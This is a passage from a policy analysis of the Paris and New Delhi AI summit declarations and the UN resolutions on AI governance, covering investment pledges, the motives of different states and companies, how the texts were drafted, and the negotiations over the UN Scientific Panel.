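The pledges from Reliance and Adani, two Indian conglomerates, add up to $210 billion. The three American companies' pledges bring the total to $277.5 billion, which is more than either official total, so the minister may have counted only part of the longer pledges. Neither conglomerate promised to spend its money within two years. Private AI investment in India was $4.1 billion in 2025, according to Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, though that figure may leave out much of the spending on data centres.

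Later evidence suggests that some of the money is real. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX formed a joint venture with Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral AI and the chipmaker Nvidia to build a large campus near Paris (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). By January 2026 developers had secured 26 of the 63 sites that officials considered suitable for data centres. Projects had secured 5.8 of the 28.6 gigawatts of power they wanted, or about a fifth, according to the French government's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). These numbers include projects announced at other investment events. According to a June 2026 list published by Euronext, Brookfield later planned to raise its pledge from 20 billion to 30 billion euros, and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised 45 billion euros for 3.1 gigawatts of capacity.

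Reliance expects to have a 120-megawatt AI facility in India by the end of 2026 (Yadav (2026), in *Reliance AGM 2026*). At SoftBank's price in France of roughly 14.5 billion euros per gigawatt, it would cost less than 2 billion euros, a small part of a $110 billion pledge. Global technology companies had committed nearly $80 billion to India by July, according to IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). That is about $12 billion more than the earlier total of $67.5 billion, if both count the same kinds of spending.

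These investors were looking for land, electricity and favourable taxes, and India had recently announced a long tax holiday for data centres. The investors did not need a declaration, but a government trying to attract them has a reason not to make catastrophe the theme of its summit. Macron presented AI as a force for progress and told investors that France, with its nuclear power, could simply "plug, baby, plug".

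India also gained standing. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute credited it with rejecting the idea that AI is a race between two powers. India joined Pax Silica the same week, which makes that independence look less complete, but its government already runs a shared facility with more than 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips used for AI. The facility gives start-ups, researchers and public bodies access to computing they might not otherwise afford. France backed a foundation for public-interest AI called Current AI. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital argued that such funds and institutions mattered far more than the communiqué.

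### Developing countries

Developing countries want access to computing power, people who can use it, and a say in the rules. Guterres put capacity first when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026. He said every country should be able to shape AI with its own skills, data and languages, and he promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI (United Nations).

The claim that exclusion is itself a risk has a practical basis. Hospitals and tax offices that run on a foreign model depend on its supplier and the supplier's government, so a price rise or an export ban could interrupt their work. A model tested mainly in English may also have faults that nobody notices until people use it in Amharic or Bengali. A country without trained specialists would have trouble finding those faults or judging the developer's assurances. Such failures could do serious damage without being catastrophic, and the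 people affected would have had no part in writing the safety rules.

This argument supports some kinds of capacity-building more than others. Training inspectors and testing models in more languages would reduce the risk of unnoticed failures, but cheap access to a model would not, and it might increase dependence on the supplier. When Xi spoke of preventing "historical injustice in AI" and Kratsios promised partner countries infrastructure under their own control, both were also offering products from their own countries.

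Rivalry between the suppliers helps the recipients, which can take American finance and Chinese training and then use whichever models suit them. Their bargaining power comes partly from their many votes in UN bodies and partly from their markets. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that over three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

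Developing countries can be interested in both inclusion and safety. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called at the Paris summit for collective efforts on governance that would "address risks and build trust" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Kenya and South Africa went further and signed a call for mandatory tests. Neither is home to a leading frontier developer, so such tests would place little burden on them, and their signatures are weaker evidence of commitment than an American or Chinese signature would be.

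### The EU and other middle powers

Middle powers have more money and expertise than most developing countries but still depend on models built elsewhere. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told the New Delhi summit that every organisation using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells models. But Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland had already made European governments worry about relying on American suppliers, and Bengio, who sells no models, also advised countries with unreliable partners to prepare a "Plan B".

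The EU has tried to gain influence by regulating AI and by building it. It has a large market and an AI law that also covers foreign companies selling there. A nonbinding declaration gives the EU allies and makes its rules look less unusual, though it adds no legal power. Torchio argues that Europe's influence abroad depends on enforcing its rules at home. In Paris, though, Macron promised to simplify regulation and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as quoted in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

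At that summit, the EU also announced InvestAI, a plan to combine 50 billion euros of public funding with 150 billion euros that companies said they would invest. The public funding would initially come from existing EU programmes, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, so some of the money had already been budgeted. The EU's gains from New Delhi were smaller but more specific. It opened an office there to connect European companies with Indian technology workers, and launched a competition to develop large European models, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

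Texts on frontier risk also offer middle powers information. If developers publish evaluation results and report serious incidents, as the Paris Call proposes, the Canadian or Dutch government can learn about a model without owning the laboratory that made it. Supporting these texts is self-interested in a sense, but other countries would benefit from the same information. The EU's safety rules also bind European developers such as Mistral, so protecting its own industry can't be the EU's only motive.

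### Companies

Businesses often prefer predictable rules, even demanding ones, to rules that might change after they have spent billions. Kratsios named a lack of regulatory certainty and a lack of public trust as the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. A joint declaration can help with trust at little expense by associating a company with governments and responsible conduct.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments require little of the companies that signed them. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Better performance in Indian languages also helps sales in India. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and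 reported that India had become its second-largest market, while OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new Indian data centre business.

Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, was encouraged that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that these issues "didn't make it to the official outcome".

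Google and Meta signed the New Delhi commitments but not the more demanding Paris Call, while Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both. This could reflect different views of the danger, or different estimates of how burdensome outside evaluation would be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the 2025 Paris summit a "missed opportunity". That criticism risked annoying a host government, but it suited a company that presents itself as careful about safety.

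The host's agenda affects what companies choose to present. CSIS found that many companies had complied with the safety commitments they made in Seoul, but that none presented its safety framework at the Paris event itself. They talked about innovation and new products instead. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on those frameworks in hotels around the city.

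### Whether catastrophic-risk language serves incumbents and rich states

Vance warned in Paris that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Kratsios added a year later that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. To see how a rule could favor incumbents, suppose it requires an evaluation that costs $20 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $40 million. The larger company might welcome the rule because its smaller competitor can't afford to comply.

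If protecting large companies and rich countries explained the declarations, large companies should favour the catastrophic-risk frame and poorer states should avoid it. The evidence on companies is mixed, and the evidence on states mostly counts against this explanation. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, America's main business lobby, called Vance's turn away from safety a "much-needed paradigm shift" (Richards (2025)). But the Chamber represents many kinds of business, so his view shows little about frontier developers. Those developers split over the Paris Call, which is better evidence and suggests that incumbents don't share one interest. Among states, Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa have each signed one of the two 2026 calls, which is hard to explain if the frame mainly protects rich countries.

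The Bletchley and Seoul texts also direct their safety demands at the developers of the most capable models. Such rules would probably not cover a small company that builds a farming app on somebody else's model.

The argument is more persuasive for challengers that are close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as the world's largest open-source model. A company that runs its model on its own servers could manage a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, but the rule would be almost impossible to meet for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Such a rule could remove some of the cheapest capable models from the countries that benefit most from them. That might still be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but those countries would bear a large share of the loss.

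American policy also benefits incumbents. In the same speech where he worried about favoring incumbents, Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, then offered to help other countries buy the resulting technology. Dropping catastrophic-risk language would therefore not by itself make the market more open, though this doesn't prove either man wrong about regulation.

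Critics have a better case about who set the agenda. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories, mostly Western. Rich states chose the participants and the first list of dangers, whatever they believed about those dangers.

### Whether inclusion language helps governments avoid safety duties

The opposite suspicion is that governments talk about sharing AI because this is easier than controlling it. Investors rarely object to a paragraph on digital skills, but they have more reason to object to compulsory testing, which could delay a product. The Paris and New Delhi texts fit this suspicion well. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained in Computer Weekly that the Paris statement failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits. Governments had little excuse for not knowing the risks, since experts had published the first full International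 AI Safety Report shortly before the Paris summit.

But the opportunity frame, rather than inclusion, may have displaced safety. DFRLab's analysis of the Paris summit found that attention had moved almost exclusively to competition. The final communiqué still covered safety, inclusion and sustainability, but leaders devoted their speeches and money to growth. The opportunity frame may have displaced inclusion too, although inclusion kept more of the text than safety did.

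The American refusal to sign in Paris is also difficult to explain as an attempt to avoid safety duties. The statement imposed no demanding ones, so a government looking for cover for inaction could have signed it. Such cover is more useful to governments that still profess concern about frontier risk than it was to Vance, who was willing to tell the room that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

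Some people sincerely thought the earlier emphasis on existential threats was a mistake. Three specialists at the University of Oxford called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" away from such rhetoric. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) dismisses the concerns of the first summit as "unrealistic science-fiction worries", and RUSI recorded similar remarks in the opening address in Paris. People who believed this were not avoiding a duty they recognised, though it became harder to believe after the incidents cited in the Call for Control.

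After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher writing for RUSI, recommended discussing frontier safety separately from inclusion. He expected the United States to accept a narrower process more easily. Separate texts also help test governments' motives, because a government that only wanted to avoid safety duties would sign the inclusion texts and refuse the safety ones. Canada and France don't fit this pattern, since both signed the Paris and New Delhi texts and then at least one of the 2026 calls. The United States signed neither call, despite their narrower focus.

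China, India, Brazil and South Korea match the pattern better. All four signed both inclusion texts, and none appears on the first list of the Call for Control or the November list of the Paris Call. But South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the most detailed safety text of the series, so a missing signature is weak evidence of avoidance.

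## How the Paris and New Delhi texts were drafted

A draft can include information missing from a list of signatories, such as a promise that one party proposed and another removed. One late draft of the 2025 Paris statement leaked in full, and journalists described parts of earlier drafts. Copies of the Paris and New Delhi texts that the European Union made for its own use are also now public.

### Why the European Union has copies

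The European Commission, the EU's executive, may not endorse an international text for the Union on its own authority, even if the text is not binding. This rule comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2016), a case about money Switzerland had promised to countries that joined the EU in 2004. In 2013, two members of the Commission signed an addendum covering Croatia without first asking the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, and the Council sued. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2016), the Court found that the Commission had acted illegally by not seeking approval before it signed. The judgment annulled the Commission's decision but kept the decision's effects in place until the EU replaced it.

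The EU institutions then had to make sure the Council saw such texts in time. Their top officials agreed on administrative steps for this, which the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) introduced. Under these steps, the Commission first announces that it intends to negotiate, and the Council authorises it to do so. Once a text is ready, the Commission brings it back to the Council, which decides whether the EU may endorse it.

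The Paris dates come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The New Delhi dates come from the drafts and from a register of EU documents, including the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) and *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

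| Stage | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Commission announces its intention | 19 November 2024 | 15 January 2026 |
| Member states see drafts | 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | 10 February 2026 (a revised draft) |
| Text for endorsement goes to the Council | 4 February 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Ambassadors consider a written vote | 5 February 2025 | 18 February 2026 |
| Text comes out | 11 February 2025 | 21 February 2026 |

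EU governments therefore had about twelve weeks' formal notice before the Paris summit, but only five before leaders met in New Delhi.

By the time EU governments voted on the Paris statement, they could do little to change its wording. They had a better chance in January, when the Commission was still collecting written comments. On 5 February 2025, the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave each government until noon the next day to answer yes or no. After two extensions, the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, and the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every government voted in favour. Italy added a statement reserving its decision on whether to join the summit's new platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details about the platform.

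The Council marked most of these papers "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation, but 27 governments receive them and some of the papers reach journalists. The New Delhi draft of 10 February and several of the Paris documents are now on the Council's website.

### What France had already decided

The Paris agenda took shape well before anyone outside the negotiations saw a draft. In a briefing for EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, France promised that the summit would build on the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. The briefing listed five topics: public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. France suggested three main results: a platform to help all countries build AI capacity, better information and standards on sustainability, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. Frontier AI was on neither list, although safety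 could have come up under "trust".

The briefing listed "malicious use," bias and misinformation among AI's risks. Malicious use does not appear in any surviving full version of the Paris statement.

Groups of officials, companies and civil society organisations had been proposing results under the five topics since June 2024, five months before the American election, so the change of administration in Washington cannot explain why frontier risk had no topic of its own. France consulted an international steering committee, and some of its members may also have wanted this agenda, but the organisers' own views seem enough to explain it. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy in charge of the preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

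The statement's praise for "energy-friendly" AI is another sign of the host's influence. eTrade for all sees "French handwriting" in that phrase, since France has a large nuclear industry and would benefit from a discussion of clean electricity.

### What the early Paris drafts promised

The early drafts were more ambitious than this agenda suggests. Frank Hersey, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, saw one in December 2024. He reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) that the organisers hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance and expected to create a new global forum. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of safety institutes would have contributed to the forum, and the institutes might have reported to it directly on what advanced models could do.

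In an early draft, signatories also "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. In the adopted statement, they only "note" those commitments. Hersey (2025) reported this change in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, and added that the declaration also no longer mentioned the work of the safety institutes' network.

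The monitoring sentence was fairly modest, since the part Hersey quotes names no monitor and sets no deadline. But the Seoul commitments included companies' pledges on frontier safety, and monitoring would have required somebody to compare those pledges with what the companies did. A developer that had ignored its pledge might have been embarrassed at the next summit. "We note" requires no such comparison. The change from monitoring to noting goes from nearly the top of the scale of operative verbs to the bottom, and it is the clearest loss of a frontier commitment in the surviving record.

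Other subjects lost ground along with safety. On 4 February 2025, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the latest drafts had scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The drafts gave more prominence to the United Nations and less to the OECD.

The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a summit document setting out promises for companies, may preserve wording that was dropped from the declaration. It quotes the declaration at length, but the quoted words are not in the adopted text. In the pledge's version, governments aim "to close all digital divides", to "protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and "to promote social justice". In the adopted version, they aim "to bridge digital divides" and the rest of that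 list is gone, although human rights come up elsewhere. The quotation probably comes from an earlier draft and was never updated.

The language on inclusion and sustainability seems to have weakened along with the language on safety, which suggests that negotiators did not trade safety for the other two. The weakening looks more like the ordinary effect of trying to satisfy many governments at once. Jessica Galissaire, who told Euronews (2025) that she was familiar with this kind of diplomacy, said that the search for the "smallest common denominator" often produces a very weak statement, or even platitudes. France had moved the summit's attention away from frontier risk months earlier, and the negotiations then weakened much of what was left, including the language on subjects France cared about.

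### The last two weeks before Paris

Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025. The Council's surviving copy of the AI Action Summit statement is from 7 February, and the French presidency released the adopted text on 11 February. The table compares these three texts with the earlier wording MLex reported, which may come from more than one draft.

| Point | Earlier drafts | Leak, 30 January | Council copy, 7 February | Adopted, 11 February |
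|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments from earlier summits | "Clear monitoring" of progress | "We note" | "We note" | "We note" |
| Network of safety institutes | Would contribute to a new forum | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Work on global governance | A new forum | Notes discussions in existing forums | Cites work on a "mapping" | Notes discussions in existing forums |
| Number of countries taking part | Not reported | "XX" | "XX" | "Over 100" |
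| Restriction to civil uses of AI | Not reported | None | In a footnote | In a footnote |
| Founders of the public-interest platform | Not reported | Not named | Not named | Nine countries, in a footnote |

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final statement identical to the leaked draft. This is nearly right, since the two differ only in the number of countries and in some footnotes, which may have been lost when Transformer copied the draft onto a web page. Both even contain the same mistake, "we take notes of efforts and discussions", where a diplomat would normally write "take note".

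Unlike the other copies, the Council's has "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" in place of the sentence about discussions in other forums. This refers to the work of a group with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier, who chaired the group for India and France, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it met for seven months and mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover. Members also compiled a review of what existing organisations were doing about those subjects. The chairs chose not to publish the review because it relied on the organisations' own reports, which the chairs could not verify.

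So the sentence on mapping was added after 30 January and removed before the summit ended, or else two versions were circulating at once. The leak and the Council's copy alone would suggest that the organisers had permanently replaced one sentence with the other. The repeated mistake suggests that they returned to the January wording, or never left it, rather than writing a new sentence. The reason may be that the review was unpublished, so governments would have been citing work that the public could not fully check, but this is a guess.

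The EU governments had probably voted for the version with the mapping sentence. The Council described its copy of 7 February as the approved text with a minor update to the title, and the summit adopted a slightly different text four days later. In this case the change hardly mattered, because neither sentence dealt with frontier AI or required anyone to act.

The last round of consultation also seems to have changed little. According to the Council's papers, the Commission's final version reflected feedback from the member states, which had discussed a draft as late as 31 January. Yet the Council's copy differs from the leak of 30 January only in that one sentence and perhaps the footnote on civil uses. Either the leaked draft already included the member states' earlier comments, or most of the later ones had no effect.

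The list of signatories to the AI Action Summit statement was still unsettled on the final day. The French presidency's first release listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and included fifteen organisations, among them the AI company Hugging Face. The copy that the Canadian government later published corrected the list of countries and dropped most of the organisations.

### How experts received the leak

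Transformer published the draft a few days before the summit, giving specialists time to object. Stuart Russell called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and a wasted chance to build on the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's safety institute, complained more specifically that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or about governments testing AI systems, and "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought the new American administration would have no interest in signing such a text, and that Britain should then seriously consider refusing too. Both governments refused, though not necessarily for his reasons.

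Another specialist, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies becoming able to build artificial general intelligence within a few years. The draft had no similar statement that could be strengthened, so the specialist was asking for a different text.

Nicolas Moës, executive director of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, was less negative. He called the proposed observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. Just before the text came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged it "not strong enough", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

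None of this criticism changed the paragraph on safety. Timing may be part of the reason. The Commission had already sent its final version to the Council on 4 February, and the member states finished voting two days later, so reopening the paragraph might have meant asking all of them again. But the organisers adopted a different sentence on governance after that vote, so small changes were still possible, such as adding a one-line promise to monitor earlier commitments.

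The French government did not answer Transformer's request for comment and seems never to have publicly explained why the monitoring sentence was removed. In May 2025, France told EU ministers in a short paper that the summit had been "a diplomatic success, but also an economic one" (Council of the EU's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025)), citing a business day and the EU's InvestAI plan as evidence. The paper did not discuss the statement's wording or mention that two governments had refused to sign.

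Singh and Verdier offer a better defence of the general approach. They argue that governments should agree on what needs governing before designing a framework for it, and they warn that a frantic race could make everyone lose sight of safety. This order makes sense for a subject that governments have hardly discussed, such as the effect of AI on small languages. It is less convincing for frontier risk, because ministers in Seoul had already agreed that thresholds for severe risk needed work and had set the Paris summit as the deadline for proposals. Returning to the general question of what needs governing left that work without a deadline.

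### The New Delhi drafts

The public record for New Delhi starts later in the process. On 15 January 2026, ahead of a meeting on 22 January, EU governments received notice that the Commission wanted to begin discussions on a possible declaration. No draft from January appears to be public. The oldest available text is the draft of the AI Impact Summit declaration that the Council circulated on 10 February. Its cover note describes it as "revised", so at least one earlier version must have existed, but the draft doesn't show what India had changed.

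Three days later, the Council of the EU circulated the text for the EU's endorsement as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The wording is the same, including the phrase "in complimentarily with existing international and other initiatives", where "complimentarily" should presumably be "complementarity". If any European government asked for changes in those three days, the text does not include them.

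The adopted declaration also follows the drafts closely. The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 emphasises international cooperation to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2026) quotes the opening, New Kerala (2026) quotes the passage on sharing AI resources, and India's Ministry of External Affairs published the conclusion. All three passages match the February wording. The opening differs slightly in that the drafts left a blank for the number of countries, while the version in The Tribune gives no number and refers only to "participants from countries and international organizations".

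The drafts help date the adopted declaration's omissions, which were noted earlier. By 10 February, the text already lacked any reference to the previous summits, the United Nations or human rights. The Paris statement referred to all three. It also named many existing initiatives, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the African Union's AI strategy, none of which the New Delhi drafts named.

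The New Delhi drafts also omit a single word, "safe". They have "secure, trustworthy and robust" where diplomats often use "safe, secure and trustworthy", a formula from the UN resolution of March 2024 that the Paris statement used twice in a slightly longer form. The formula is so familiar that the omission was probably deliberate, but readers can easily supply the missing word. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), based on a draft that the EU was still considering on 20 February, summarised the aim as making AI "safe and trustworthy".

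The ten uses of "voluntary" were also in place by 10 February. Each of the draft's seven thematic parts has at least one, as does the conclusion, and the part on secure and trusted AI has the most, with three. The drafters wrote "voluntary and non-binding" in three places, although the text usually does no more than "take note" of something. The repetition suggests that at least one delegation worried about future claims that it had accepted an obligation, or that India expected such a worry and addressed it in advance.

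### Whether weaker wording brought more signatures

By 30 January, the Paris draft no longer included the monitoring promise or the safety institutes, yet the United States and Britain still refused to sign. The simplest explanation for such dilution is that hosts weaken the language to gain signatures, but in Paris this failed with two of the most important governments.

The drafters also kept two of the three subjects that Washington reportedly opposed, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations, and the UN became more prominent as the drafting went on. The third, existential risk, was missing from the leaked draft onwards. These were odd choices if France was trying to write a text that the Trump administration could sign. Perhaps France cared more about developing countries, most of which want the UN to have a role, or perhaps the American demands came too late to affect a text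 that EU governments were already approving.

The New Delhi declaration omitted any mention of the UN or human rights, as well as the Paris language on diversity, and both the United States and Britain endorsed it. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the result a diplomatic victory for India.

These omissions probably helped win over Washington, but India was also a different host with its own relations with the United States. This account fits Britain less well, because the New Delhi text did not address its stated complaints about the Paris text.

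The comparison shows rather little about whether safety language on frontier risk deters countries from signing. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement, which had hardly any such language, but signed the New Delhi declaration, which had none. A better test would be a summit text that kept the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds but left out the UN and the language on diversity. Neither host offered one, so the safety wording may have been conceded without anyone learning whether it was an obstacle.

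The drafts also do not record who asked for each change, and the governments' comments are mostly unavailable. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a draft for the meeting of 31 January, and another entry in the same register lists Austria's comments on it, but neither entry displays the text. The American, Chinese and Indian delegations' papers would reveal even more. Almost all the surviving documents passed through Brussels, so it is easy to overestimate how much of the bargaining took place there.

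The missing Paris drafts could help show whether the Trump administration pressed for the promise of monitoring to be removed. EU governments saw versions on 14 and 21 January 2025, and President Trump took office on 20 January. If the promise was already gone by the 14th, pressure from the new administration is an unlikely explanation. If it was removed only after that, the explanation becomes more plausible, although France, another government or a company could still have been responsible.

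The early promise also does not prove that governments would have agreed to a stronger statement. Hosts sometimes put ambitious sentences into a first draft expecting them to be cut, and a sentence may have drawn no objections yet only because few governments have read it. Better evidence would be a government that proposed specific wording on safety and found others willing to accept it. Britain comes closest, since a British source claimed that the country had tried and failed to amend the Paris text, but the wording it wanted has never become public.

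## What negotiations and votes at the United Nations show

Nearly every state belongs to the UN General Assembly, and the UN publishes many of its drafts. The Assembly's record is therefore a better test than the summits of whether nearly all governments can agree on a text about frontier AI. Many of these governments have had little say elsewhere. According to a UN concept note (2025), 118 countries were absent from all the prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

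### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal as resolution 78/311, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Both resolutions passed without a vote.

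The American resolution is called *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, and the Chinese one *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Neither describes a model escaping human control. The American title mentions safety, but as a quality of the systems that will help countries develop. The American text goes further on human rights and calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, language China could quote against American limits on chip exports.

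Each country gave up little by supporting the other's text. China did not object to the American resolution's goal of sustainable development, and the Chinese resolution repeated the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". If the United States had opposed the Chinese resolution, American diplomats would have had to explain to developing countries why those countries should not get help with AI. The two governments probably agreed so easily because neither resolution required them to do anything about their own most capable models.

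### The Global Digital Compact

The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the negotiations, China worked with the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), they promoted strict sovereignty, non-interference and a leading role for states.

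The opening paragraphs of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* changed little in the last three months of negotiation. The second revision, dated 26 June 2024, starts with the benefits of digital technology, then turns to unequal access and then to the "pace and power" of new technologies. The adopted text keeps this order. Its third paragraph recognises "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", a phrase that could cover frontier risk but doesn't name it.

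The adopted opening did drop one sentence from the June version, which stated that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN language, that mostly means money and technology. The goal of closing the divides remained. As in the Paris drafts, wording on inclusion also became weaker.

The Compact's most important decision on AI was to create two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments left the details for later, so the harder negotiation took place in 2025.

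### Seven versions of one resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the two bodies. They began with the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized what governments had said in consultations, and then issued a first draft and four revisions. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

| Version | The Panel's work | Who chooses its members | Political result of the Dialogue |
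|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assessments, early warnings and targeted research | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Nonbinding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assessments, on research areas its experts define | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Assessments, including an annual summary of existing research | An independent committee of 20 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
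| Revision 2, 4 June | One "non-prescriptive" annual report, with thematic briefs | Secretary-General recommends 40, Assembly appoints | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As before, with working groups | As before | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As before | As before | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As before | As before | Consultations on "common understandings" |

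The biggest cut affecting frontier risk came early in the negotiations. The elements paper proposed that the Panel scan for future developments, offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" and assess what AI systems can do. The zero draft still included "capabilities" among the subjects of the Panel's assessments, but the UN (2025) draft of 4 June listed only opportunities, risks and impacts. By then the Panel's job was to synthesise and analyse existing research.

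Much of the best evidence about frontier models is not in published research. Developers and safety institutes learn about a dangerous capability by testing a model, sometimes before its release. A panel that summarises the literature once a year may describe that capability only after the model has been in use for months. The Panel can still issue thematic briefs when it considers them necessary, and the resolution does not forbid it from warning about something it finds in existing work.

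Business groups had asked for a limit like this. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for the text to make clear that the Panel would not conduct new research. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and internet companies, added "building on existing research" to its copy of the zero draft. But ICC's proposed wording kept "capabilities" and included a instruction for the Panel to draw on the work of AI safety institutes, so business pressure doesn't explain why the final text has neither. Under the Compact, the Panel was already supposed to draw on existing research networks, so any cautious government could cite the Compact to argue against original research.

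"Non-prescriptive" means the Panel may describe options but not recommend one. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, works under a similar rule and has still been very influential. The rule also makes it harder for a government to dismiss an inconvenient finding as politics.

Negotiators also removed a proposed political body, a "Plenary on AI" made up of member states. CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, reports in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* that under the first revision the plenary would have met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and helped to choose the committee that appointed the Panel's members. The second revision dropped both the plenary and the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This left governments without a permanent place to act on the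 Panel's findings, but it also gave them fewer chances to interfere with those findings.

The longest argument was about whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. The third revision (UN, 2025) planned a resolution on AI governance, but this proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The fourth (UN, 2025) replaced the resolution with a declaration. A letter from Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador, and her Spanish colleague put this version under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one evidently did, because the text the Assembly adopted in August calls only for consultations to agree on "common understandings".

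Some changes made the Panel stronger. The third revision required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second had only encouraged. It also restored the Panel's power to form working groups and consult outside experts, and banned UN employees from membership. But nearly all the powers that would have helped the Panel act quickly on frontier AI were gone by June.

### The limit to civilian uses

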